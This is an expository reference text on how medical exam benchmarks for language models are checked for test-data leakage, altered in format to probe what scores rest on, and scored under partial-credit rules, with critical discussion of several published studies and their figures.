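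To check BenchMarker, people searched for 229 questions by hand on four search engines and found 54% of them. When BenchMarker flagged a question, it was right 86% of the time. Its agreement with the human searchers was only moderate (κ = 0.44), mainly because it missed many copies. Judging by the published accuracy figures, it found about 56% of the copies in the sample. Google's automated service returns only some of the pages a person would see, so a low count from a tool like this is weak evidence that a dataset is not online.

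BenchMarker found copies of 45% of the MMLU questions it checked. Ten models averaged 85% on these questions and 75% on the rest. (The paper's table gives the gap as 11.20, but that is a relative change. The difference is about 10 points.)

This could be a large leakage effect, but the other benchmarks do not support that explanation. On eight of the twelve, models did slightly worse on the copied questions. Two of the other four, HellaSwag and SocialIQA, seem to have had very few copied questions. MMLU's questions range from school subjects to professional exams, and websites may copy the easier ones more often. Comparing copied and uncopied questions within each subject would help settle whether leakage explains the difference.

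When a developer publishes its training data, searching that data is more direct. Balepur and colleagues searched public training collections for each exact stem, and the results agreed less well with the human labels. But the labels recorded whether a question was on the web, and such a question can still be missing from a particular collection, so some of the disagreements may not be errors.

Whether a page also gives the answer matters more than whether it contains the question. Lasik and colleagues searched for questions from the autumn 2023 Polish medical final and specialist exams. For the final, GPT-5 mini classified 169 of the 194 pages returned as containing the question, but only 36 as also containing the correct answer. Many of the others were paid study sites that show the question but hide the answer. For the specialist exams, the search found no page with both.

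That last result gives limited reassurance because the search clearly missed at least one source. The exam centre itself publishes specialist papers and their keys behind a CAPTCHA. The researchers used Tavily, a search service that agreed poorly with human searchers (κ = 0.20) when Balepur and colleagues tested it on English questions.

### Completing a truncated question

Another approach is to give a model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. A model that reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word was almost certainly trained on it.

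Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models this way on 180 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. Each model completed every question twice. One prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact ending, and the other described the text only as a medical exam question. A model that has memorised the dataset should reproduce the ending more closely when the prompt names the dataset.

They compared each ending with the real one using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the real ending has m words and the model's has n, the usual formula is

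ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose a question ends "has a fever and a stiff neck" and the model writes "has a high fever and neck pain". Each has seven words, and they share five ("has a fever and neck"), so the score is 10/14, or 71%. A model that was only guessing can score this high on a short ending, so the test works better on long passages.

The average score was 22.4% when the prompt named the dataset and 22.3% when it did not. The models produced near-exact endings in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the dataset and in four when it did not. These models cannot recite much of the three datasets.

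Models that can't reproduce exam questions word for word may still have learned some of the answers. A model could have learned that a patient with a wasp sting needs adrenaline without retaining the wording of the case. Developers also train chat models to be helpful, which may make them worse at continuing a document word for word. In a variant of the test, researchers hide one wrong option and ask the model to fill it in. According to Nananukul and Kejriwal, GPT-4 supplied the exact missing option for 57% of MMLU questions in an earlier study. Wrong options are harder to infer than right ones, though a model could easily complete a list such as 10, 20 and 30 without having seen it.

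### Recognising the original wording

The Data Contamination Quiz, developed by Golchin and Surdeanu, tests whether a model can pick out the original test question from several altered versions. This is easier than reciting the question. A model that picks the original more often than expected may have seen it.

Lasik and colleagues gave this quiz to six models using the Polish medical and dental finals from spring 2015, 2020 and 2026, with 200 questions from each year. The result for each model is a range for the share of questions it had seen. Some ranges are wide: PLLuM-12B's for 2020 runs from about 10% to 26.5%. These are the midpoints:

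| Model | 2015 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 20.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% |
| PLLuM-12B | 16.3% | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8% | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9.0% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 11.1% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Meditron3-70B | 9.5% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Average | 14.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |

The models' training ended before the 2026 exam, so if the quiz measured leakage well, the estimates for that exam should be much lower than the others. They are about the same. Lasik and colleagues take the results as a sign of limited leakage.

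A weak detector would explain these results just as well. Google released MedGemma in May 2025, so an estimate of about 7% leakage for a spring 2026 exam looks like a false alarm. The model may choose the original because it reads more naturally than the altered versions. If the quiz produces a similar number of false alarms on every exam, the true figure for 2015 could be close to zero. But the quiz could also be missing real leakage. With 200 questions per year and estimates around 14%, two years would have to differ by about seven percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

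A model may also have been trained on many of the 2026 exam's questions before the exam took place, because most of each medical final now comes from the public question pool. This could keep the 2026 estimate high even if the quiz worked perfectly. Running the quiz only on questions from outside the pool would remove the problem, but would leave too few for a precise estimate. The quiz also tests only whether a model recognises a question's wording, which it may do without being able to give the key.

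### Testing the dataset's original order

A language model assigns a probability to any text. If it has trained on a dataset file many times, it may have learned the order of the questions and so assign the file a higher probability in its published order than in a shuffled one. A model that has never trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability.

The researcher scores the published order, shuffles the questions N times, and counts the shuffles that score at least as high. If there are k of these, then

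p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 10,000 shuffles and k = 4, p is about 0.0005. The test gives one result for the whole dataset and cannot identify which questions leaked. It also requires the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, applied a version of this test to models that answer questions about medical images. They ran four models on three test sets, and two of the 12 combinations gave a p-value below 0.01: LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, and Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE. But BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical image questions, gave almost the same result on PathVQA as LLaVA-OneVision. Xu and colleagues concluded that PathVQA's file probably groups questions by source slide, and that this order caused the false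 positive. On SLAKE, BLIP-2 showed nothing unusual.

They also tested a public copy of a larger set, OmniMedVQA. All five models preferred the published order, while BLIP-2 did not. They recommend treating that copy as contaminated.

This conclusion seems too strong. The shuffles only rearrange the saved score for each question, so they can detect a pattern in how scores vary through the file, but not whether a model has learned the order of the questions. Such a pattern could also arise if the file groups similar questions and the five newer models all do well on the same groups. BLIP-2 is older and might not share their strengths. A better test would be to run the models again on shuffled versions of the file.

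The audit is more convincing about which methods fail. For each model, Xu and colleagues ranked the SLAKE questions by how well the model predicted their least predictable words. Two of the models had the same top 25 questions, when fewer than one shared question would be expected by chance. The researchers at first attributed this to shared training data, but when they added BLIP-2, its top 25 were the same too. Most of these questions had very short answers, such as "yes" or the name of an organ, which many models could predict easily.

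Image matching also produced false alarms. About a fifth of SLAKE's images closely resembled one of 1.85 million figures collected from research papers. The researchers looked at all 20 flagged images and found at most one possible duplicate. The others showed different patients from the same angle. The models did not consistently assign higher probabilities to the right answers for flagged images than for unflagged ones.

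### Comparing exam years

If leakage raises scores, a model should do better on exams published before its training cutoff than on later ones. Lasik and colleagues compared scores by year on English versions of the Polish medical and dental finals and found no visible decline. Scores on the 2025 papers were often close to the 2020–2024 average, and the 2026 scores did not stand out.

The reused questions weaken this comparison as well, and a new paper may also happen to be easier. Comparing two models with different cutoffs can correct for difficulty. Suppose both models could have seen an old exam, but only the newer model could have seen a recent one:

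| | Old exam | Recent exam | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| Newer model | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

The newer model's two-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the recent exam is. The other four points of the older model's drop may be the advantage it had from seeing the old exam. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which is more plausible for models of similar ability. Using several models of each age would make the estimate more reliable.

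### Rebuilding a question from its options

In the most detailed medical experiment, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether models could reconstruct exam questions from memory. They took 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, gave twelve models only the answer options and the type of exam, and asked each model to write the question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each generated question asked the same thing as the original.

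The leading models rebuilt about a quarter of them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus managed 26.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 9.3%. Every model was more accurate on the questions it could rebuild. These are the averages:

| | Options shown | Options withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model rebuilt | 88.4% | 62.9% |
| Questions it did not rebuild | 81.0% | 48.4% |
| Difference | 7.4 points | 14.5 points |

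The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are about 1.8 times as high for rebuilt questions in both columns. The difference in scores is about twice as large when the options are withheld, mostly because scores with the options are already near the maximum.

The models gave most of their correct answers on questions they could not rebuild. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt and correctly answered 25% of all the questions, and correctly answered another 64% that it could not rebuild. Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that memorisation can explain only the 25%. This claim is too strong, because a model could remember which correct answer goes with a patient's symptoms and still fail to rebuild the case from four drug names.

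**Easy questions could produce the whole difference in accuracy between rebuilt questions and the others.** Suppose no questions have leaked, and half of the test is easy. Models answer 95% of the easy questions correctly and rebuild 30% of them. They answer 70% of the hard questions correctly and rebuild 10%. Accuracy would then be 88.8% on rebuilt questions and 80.9% on the others, almost exactly what the experiment found.

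Some answer options also make the question obvious, as the four allergy drugs did in the repaired wasp-sting question. A model that had never seen the case could guess the question from these options and would probably get credit for rebuilding it. BenchMarker's test for answer cues counts the same kind of match as a sign of reasoning rather than memory.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's checks suggest that the models rebuilt questions mostly by inference. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 rebuilt questions that the judge had accepted. Both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail from an original question. This is weak evidence, since the models had been prompted to keep the question minimal and not to invent patient details.

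A stronger check compares different models on the same question. Models that had rebuilt a question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than models that had not (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). The difference in the table therefore comes from some questions being easier, not from an advantage for the models that rebuilt them. But a question that had leaked into all twelve models could also look easy, and this check would not reveal the leak.

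Another control used newly written questions to test the judge. A model outside the experiment wrote new versions of 120 benchmark questions, including full paraphrases and short questions about a different fact. The judge accepted 119 of the 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. On a wider set of pairs, it agreed with separate raters 93.3% of the time. A lenient judge therefore probably does not explain the rebuilding rates.

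A control for the models would require unpublished questions matched to the originals in subject and difficulty. If GPT-5.6 Luna also rebuilt a quarter of those from their options, the original result would be almost no evidence that it had memorized the published ones. If it rebuilt only 5%, leakage would probably explain most of the difference.

### How many points leakage adds

The effect of leakage on a score depends on how many questions leaked and how much each one helped:

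inflation = s × g

Here s is the share of questions that leaked, and g is how much more accurate the model is on them than it would have been without the leak. In the rebuilding experiment, models rebuilt 18% of the questions on average and were 7.4 points more accurate on those. If leakage caused the whole difference, it would have raised the overall score by 0.18 × 7.4, or about 1.3 points. For MMLU, the same calculation with BenchMarker's figures gives 0.45 × 10, or 4.5 points.

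Both values of g are probably too high, since they include any difference in difficulty. But both values of s may be too low, since each method misses some leaked questions, so neither result is a true upper limit.

Balepur and colleagues have some evidence that the overall effect is small. Removing every question that BenchMarker had found online lowered the ten models' average scores across all twelve benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Removing the same number of questions at random lowered most of these averages by nearly as much. The ranking of the models did not change. But the developers may all have trained their models on the same leaked questions, which could inflate every score without changing the ranking.

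A researcher with an open model could measure g directly by training two copies, one with the test questions and keys and one without, and comparing their scores. This would show how much a known amount of exposure helps, but not how much exposure a commercial model had.

### Which tests to combine

Finding an exam question online shows only that a model could have seen it, while a long, exact completion is strong evidence that it did. The two tests can therefore give different results without contradicting each other. Many exam questions are online, yet the models in the completion test could reproduce almost none of them. Developers may have filtered out the pages, or the models may have learned the facts but not the wording. A negative result on either test does not rule out that a model learned the answer key, a translation or the source article.

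The rebuilding test is most useful before a new dataset is released. Models cannot have memorized an unpublished question, so if several can rebuild it, its options reveal too much. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend rewriting such questions. A dataset builder should also search for each question on at least two search engines, and record separately whether the question, the answer key and any source article are online.

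The builder should then hold back some questions, chosen at random so that they match the public ones. After release, the builder can score new models on both sets and run the completion test and the quiz on each. The rate at which those two tests flag unpublished questions as recognized is their false-alarm rate. The builder should also score models that predate the dataset on both sets, in case one set is harder by chance.

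A small set of held-back questions can reveal only a large effect. For a model that scores about 85%, each set needs roughly 800 questions to give a good chance of detecting a five-point advantage. The French article exam produces new questions so slowly that collecting that many would take more than 25 years. The order test needs no new questions, but CareMedEval would be a poor candidate for it if its file lists the questions article by article, because the test could then give a false alarm like the one Xu and colleagues found in PathVQA. Shuffling whole articles, with each article's questions kept together, would avoid this problem, but with only 37 articles the test might miss real leakage.

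## Changing the format to see what a score rests on

A model that has memorised the correct option, or picks it out by its wording, may fail when the same case appears in another format. Researchers can test for this without access to the training data by keeping the clinical case the same, changing the answer format, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. But a new format can also make a question harder, or even unanswerable, for someone who understands the medicine, so a fall in accuracy needs as much checking as the original score.

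### One patient in six formats

The first question in this reference was about a man with a hot, swollen big toe who had recently started a thiazide diuretic. The table shows the main format changes that researchers have tried, each applied to that question.

| Version | What the model receives | Correct response | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cellulitis, gout, osteoarthritis, septic arthritis, stress fracture | Gout | 20% |
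| New labels | The same options, numbered I to V | II | 20% |
| Reversed task | The same options, with an instruction to pick the four wrong ones | All except gout | 20% |
| Key replaced | "None of the other answers" in place of gout | None of the other answers | 20% |
| Set of statements | Three statements about his condition | The exact set of true ones | 14% |
| Options withheld | The case and the question | "Gout" in any wording | Near 0% |

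The three statements could be that (1) thiazides can raise uric acid, (2) a normal uric acid level rules out gout, and (3) fluid from the joint would probably contain crystals. The first and third are true.

New labels should make no difference to anyone who knows the answer, but replacing the key is a much bigger change. In the original, a candidate only has to see that gout fits better than the other four diagnoses. In the altered version, the candidate must be confident enough to reject all four, and a doctor cannot completely exclude septic arthritis without testing fluid from the joint. Because the stem asks for the "most likely" diagnosis, a candidate could defend choosing septic arthritis once gout is off the list.

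### Replacing the key

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was now correct, and 68 questions passed. Six models answered both versions of those 68, reasoning step by step.

| Model | Original | Key replaced | Fall in points |
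|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The article's text gives different falls for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but the table's figures agree with its own counts of correct answers. The published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so they probably come from an earlier set of 74 questions.)

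Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should score about the same on both. A commentary, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), repeats the argument. Lucky guesses cannot explain the fall in scores, since both versions have the same number of options. But the argument holds only if rejecting every option is no harder than recognising the best one, and the gout question shows why that is doubtful. The change also adds a "none of the above" option to every question, which is an item-writing flaw.

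The clinician rejected 32 questions. If those judgments were correct, replacing the key without a check would spoil about 32% of MedQA's questions, give or take nine points. Later studies made the replacement automatically.

Newer models seem to do better. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) comes closest to repeating the test on a recent model. It removes the correct option from 100 MedQA questions and invites the model to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still chose a wrong option on 12% of them, and the worst models did so on about 20%. GPT-5.5 scored 94% with the correct option present, so it lost roughly six points, compared with GPT-4o's 37. The invitation to abstain probably helped, and a remaining option may have been defensible in some of the 12%.

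Mathematics questions are a cleaner test because their answers are unambiguous. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered 97.5% of the original questions correctly. When no option was valid, it recognised this only 85.6% of the time, even though the instructions mentioned the possibility. Ambiguity in medical questions is therefore unlikely to fully explain the drops in MedQA scores.

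### A reluctance to answer "none"

Some of the fall may come from a learned tendency to avoid "none", which is unrelated to medical knowledge. In nearly every exam question a model was trained on, one of the specific options was correct.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) ran a test in *ReMedQA* that can measure the habit, although that was not their purpose. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options", hid the stem, and asked three models to answer from the options alone. A model with no preference would choose "none" 25% of the time.

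| Model | Chose "none" without the stem | MedQA, original | MedQA, key replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 91.8% | 73.0% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 94.4% | 72.4% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 91.4% | 58.1% | 33.3 |

The model least likely to choose "none" also had the largest drop in score when it could see the whole question. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the instructions told them to recall the answer from their training, which may have discouraged "none". Still, the tendency to avoid "none" clearly exists before the model has read anything about a patient.

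The two higher scores in the fourth column are also about as high as they could be. Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the key with "none" in every question, so if "none" is really correct in only about 68% of MedQA questions, a perfect doctor would score about 68%.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found a similar pattern with image questions. When models received the questions without the images, replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised their accuracy by five to eight points. "Unknown" was a reasonable answer without the image, but the models apparently treated it as a weak distractor.

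### The Polish alterations

Lasik and colleagues altered about two-thirds of their Polish exam questions, using search patterns to find suitable ones. Many of the original questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options. For the gout patient, the options might be "1 only", "1 and 2", "1 and 3", "2 and 3" and "all of the above". A candidate who knows that statement 2 is false and statement 3 is true can choose "1 and 3" without knowing anything about thiazides. The altered question removes the combinations, so the model has to judge every statement.

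A second alteration removes options that refer to other options. In one question about what six-month-old infants typically do, the key is "answers A and B are correct". Lasik and colleagues removed that option, so the model has to select both A (supporting themselves on extended arms) and B (passing a toy from hand to hand). A third alteration replaces the key with "none of the answers is correct". A fourth removes all the options, and the results below do not include it.

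Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B did best overall. Its scores on the English version of the medical final were:

| Alteration | Original form | Altered form | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of statements removed | 83.5% | 63.0% | 20.5 |
| Options about other options removed | 82.1% | 51.2% | 30.9 |
| Key replaced | 89.0% | 57.0% | 32.0 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 28.5 points on the English exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones across the three alterations. The loss of lucky guesses explains little of this drop. By the guessing formula, a model that scores 77% with five options knows about 72% of the answers, so a format that made guessing impossible would lower its score by only about six points.

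Requiring a model to get the whole set of statements right, as CareMedEval does, probably explains more. A model that judges each statement with 90% accuracy would get all four statements of a question right only 66% of the time. A model that scores 63% on such questions may therefore still judge the great majority of individual statements correctly.

The results with the key replaced are much harder to interpret as a measure of knowledge. On the English medical final, 14 of the 21 models scored below the 20% expected from blind guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 14%, but two studies, by Bedi and colleagues and by Cocchieri and colleagues, each found that it scored about 42% on MedQA questions with the key replaced. The exams differ, and so do the instructions. The two MedQA studies had the model reason first, while the Polish set-up required it to answer immediately with a letter.

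One small medical model, MediPhi, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version of the medical final when "none" replaced the correct answer, but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards "none" in Polish. Since "none" is correct in every question of this type, a program that always chose it would score 100%.

The remedy is to add questions in which "none" replaces a distractor and the key stays. Let h be how often a model chooses "none" when it is correct, and f how often it does so when it is wrong. A simple measure of whether the model can tell the two cases apart is

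discernment = h − f

If MediPhi chose "none" on 61% of the first kind and 55% of the second, its discernment would be 6 points. A model that chose "none" on 14% and 1% would have a discernment of 13 points, despite scoring much lower on the altered questions.

### Withholding the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave their twelve models only the stems of the 2,576 questions from the rebuilding experiment and had them write their own answers. Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether each answer matched the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

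| Questions | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |

Every model's score fell by at least 23 points when the answer options were removed. Removing them also separated models that had tied. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7% on MedQA with the options, but 76.5% and 70.2% without them. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, also drops its options because multiple-choice scores had bunched near the top.

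Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options. Some of it certainly does, because models can guess when they don't know the answer. If they guess blindly among four options, removing the options would lower the average model's score by about six points. If they can always narrow the choice to two, the drop would be about 18 points. Ruling out two options takes medical knowledge, though less than producing the answer.

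The models also seem to have reasoned less without the options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question in the multiple-choice runs and 530 in the open-ended ones, and MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 and 180. These totals include the instructions, which may have been longer in the multiple-choice runs and so may explain part of the difference. But the two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B had the largest drops in both token use and accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models depend on the options, but shorter reasoning is at least as good an explanation.

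*ROUNDS* (2026) also reports lower scores when the answer options are removed. Seven models averaged 76.9% on diagnosis questions with options and 57.0% without. On one of its dermatology sets, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%.

### The same models under another procedure

Cocchieri and colleagues also withheld the options from MedQA but got very different results from Nananukul and Kejriwal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored about 85% with options in both studies. Without them, it scored 62.0% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study and 83.9% in Cocchieri and colleagues' study. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by 22 points in the former and by two in the latter. All six small models that Cocchieri and colleagues tested scored higher without the options.

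The model's medical knowledge was presumably the same in both studies, so most of the 20-point difference must come from how the researchers asked the questions and graded the answers.

Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the last sentence of each question to make sense on its own, and discard questions that needed their options. It discarded only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, but more than a quarter of MedMCQA's. One discarded MMLU question asks the candidate to complete a sentence saying what "insensible loss" (water lost unnoticed through the skin and breath) "does not come from". Without the options, almost any answer would be correct.

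Nananukul and Kejriwal do not describe such a filter. If 28% of their MedMCQA questions could not be answered without the options, and the models scored zero on those, these questions alone would account for about 21 of the 36 points lost.

In the second study, a language model matched each written answer to one of the original options, and another model judged the answers that matched none. One question is about which step is most directly necessary for a beating muscle cell to relax, and the key is "Efflux of calcium ions". A model might reasonably write that the cell pumps calcium back into its internal store, which is how heart cells remove most of it. A grader given only the key could reject this answer, but it would probably accept it if it were also given the distractors, which all describe an influx.

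The second method is fairer to good answers but also more lenient with vague ones. "Crystal arthritis" would count as gout because no other option is close. The method therefore restores some of the help that the options provided, so the true effect of withholding them on scores probably lies between the two results.

Both teams checked their graders. In the second study, people agreed with 95.5% of a sample of 300 matches, and a medical expert found about 81% of 200 verdicts fully correct for answers that matched no option. In the first study, a veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts and called the other borderline. But the veterinarian was checking whether answers matched the key, and an answer can be right without matching it.

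MedGemma 4B's multiple-choice scores on MedQA differ by 20 points between the two studies (85.5% and 65.7%). Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the model through an outside service, and the two teams may not have tested the same system. Its 40-point fall, the largest in the first study, is therefore weak evidence about medical models.

In the second study, GPT-5-mini scored 94.4% on MedQA with the stem and options, 90.1% with the stem alone and 44.1% with the options alone. The options contain a lot of information, but this model's score seems to depend very little on it.

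### Where doctors and automatic graders disagree

The Polish study has the best evidence on grading open-ended answers. Six medical experts judged answers from four models, and Lasik and colleagues measured how well 743 of these judgements agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's (κ = 0.649). The experts accepted 220 of the answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270. These figures imply that they disagreed on about 116 answers, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted about 83 answers that the experts rejected.

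Errors by this grader would therefore have raised the open-ended scores by about seven points overall, so they cannot explain why the scores were low. Qwen3.5-122B, again the best model, averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions.

Faulty questions are a more likely cause. The experts discarded 167 of 1,200 items (14%) because the question was unclear, outdated or otherwise invalid, even though the open-ended questions had passed the study's strictest filter.

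A senior physician also examined cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges. Of 71 usable cases, 20 involved an answer that was valid for the open-ended wording but differed from the key. The experts accepted 19 of these. In three cases, the question asked for a false statement, and the model had made one up. In 14 other cases, the model gave the expected answer and then added something wrong, and the experts rejected all 14. The AI judges tended to reject the valid alternatives and accept the answers with added errors, because they looked mainly for the content of the key. One expert, whom the researchers later excluded as an outlier, had judged 13 of the 20 valid alternatives, so these may be less common than they appear.

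A doctor who reads "gout, so give him antibiotics" will notice that the treatment doesn't fit the diagnosis. Grading instructions could require an AI judge to check for such mismatches and to accept any answer that fits the question as written.

### Requiring the same answer every time

Cocchieri and colleagues built ReMedQA to measure how stable a model's answers are. It contains 3,154 questions, each in seven versions: the original, the correct option moved to position D, no labels, Roman numerals, the reversed task, the key replaced, and open-ended. They define two measures:

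ReAcc = questions answered correctly in all seven versions / all questions

ReCon = questions given the same answer in all seven versions / all questions

A model that answers "septic arthritis" to every version of the gout question is consistent but wrong, so the question counts towards ReCon but not ReAcc. When "none" replaces the correct answer, choosing it counts as choosing gout.

| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc without the "none" version |
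|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 60.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 24.9% |

A model's ReAcc cannot exceed its accuracy on its worst version. GPT-5-mini does worst when the key is replaced, with an accuracy of 64.1%, so its ReAcc of 58.0% is not far below the maximum. If its mistakes had been scattered at random over the seven versions, its ReAcc would have been about 29%. GPT-5-mini's low ReAcc therefore mostly reflects one difficult version, the one whose key is least trustworthy.

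Leaving that version out also changes a conclusion about medical training. Across all seven versions, two of the three medical models in the study have a lower ReAcc than the general models they come from. Across the other six, all three have a higher ReAcc.

The simplest changes are the most informative because they leave the medical task unchanged. Moving the correct option to D lowered GPT-5-mini's score by half a point. Labelling the options with Roman numerals lowered it by almost ten points, from 90.6% to 80.8%, but didn't lower Llama 3.3 70B's score. GPT-5-mini's drop isn't evidence of weaker medical knowledge. The marking program may have misread some of its answers, or the model may have made mistakes converting an option into a numeral. The same caution should apply to larger drops after more complicated changes.

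### Controls that would settle the question

None of these studies had doctors answer the altered questions. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of the drop in a model's score comes from the format itself.

Twenty doctors could each answer 100 MedQA questions, 50 in the original form and 50 with the key replaced. Ten of them would get the two halves swapped, so that every question appeared equally often in both forms. At two minutes per question, this would take about 67 hours and measure the drop in the doctors' scores to within about four points. If doctors, who understand the medicine, dropped 15 points, from 85% to 70%, only seven of the 22 points GPT-5-mini lost would need a special explanation. If the doctors' scores barely dropped, Bedi and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

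The doctors should also answer some questions without the options. If they give different answers and other doctors accept more than one, the stem does not determine the answer and the question should not count against a model.

The disagreement over withheld options would be easier to resolve. Nananukul and Kejriwal have published their models' answers, so another team could regrade GPT-OSS-20B's answers by matching them to the original options. If its score rose from 62% to nearly 84%, grading would explain the difference between the studies. If it stayed near 62%, the rewritten questions or the amount of reasoning would be more likely causes, and new runs could vary them one at a time.

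Researchers could also ask for a written answer first and then show the same model the options. If a model writes "calcium goes back into its store" and then picks "Efflux of calcium ions", its written answer already had the physiology right. But if it writes "stress fracture" for the man with the swollen toe and switches to gout when the options include it, its correct answer depended on the options.

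## Scoring answers and stating the uncertainty

The obvious score for an exam with one right answer per question is *accuracy*, the share of questions answered correctly. On a multiple-response exam, an answer can be partly right, and the score depends heavily on how much credit partly right answers get. GPT-4.1's answers to CareMedEval, given without step-by-step reasoning, score 0.49 under one common scoring rule and 0.84 under another.

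### Five ways to score one answer

Suppose the key is B, C and E, and a model chooses B and C. The exact match ratio gives no credit because the two sets differ.

The *F1 score* gives partial credit. It combines *precision*, the share of the chosen options that are correct (here 2/2), with *recall*, the share of the correct options that the model chose (2/3):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8

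The *Hamming score* treats the question as five true-or-false judgements. The model correctly chose B and C and correctly left out A and D, so it gets 4/5, which is also 0.8.

*Intersection over union* excludes options that are in neither the key nor the model's answer. It is the number of options in both sets (two) divided by the number in at least one (three), which gives 0.67. It is also called the Jaccard coefficient, the name used in the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.jaccard_score*.

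An answer's score on the French exam depends on the number of mismatches, meaning options that the candidate wrongly chose or left out. CNG, the public body that runs the exam, gives 1 mark for no mismatches, 0.5 for one, 0.2 for two and 0 for three or more (*Règles générales de notation*, 2024). The model missed only E, so it gets 0.5.

| Answer (key: B, C, E) | Exact match | F1 | Hamming | Intersection over union | French exam |
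|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| B, C, D | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| All five options | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

On a five-option question whose correct answers are B, C and E, a model that chooses every option earns an F1 of 0.75 without any medical knowledge. A model that chooses only A, which is wrong, still earns a Hamming score of 0.2 because it correctly left out D.

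French examiners can also mark an option as *essential* or *unacceptable*. A candidate who leaves out an essential option or chooses an unacceptable one gets zero for the whole question. CNG's example asks which letters are vowels, with "e" marked essential, "y" also correct, "z" unacceptable and "l" merely wrong. A student who chooses only "e" gets 0.5, while one who chooses only "y" gets 0.

Bonzi and colleagues score CareMedEval with a slightly more generous version of these rules, giving 0.25 instead of 0.2 for two mismatches. The 0.2 score was already in CNG's *Règles générales de notation* (2023), which described it as the existing practice.

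CareMedEval's scoring also seems more lenient on single-answer questions. CNG scores these all or nothing, which is equivalent to treating the right option as essential and every other option as unacceptable. About 100 of CareMedEval's questions have only one correct option, but the dataset lists essential options for just 23 questions and unacceptable ones for 19. On the rest, a model that picks one wrong option instead of the right one has two mismatches and gets 0.25 under the stated rule. A student who gave the same answer would get nothing if the exam had announced that only one option was correct.

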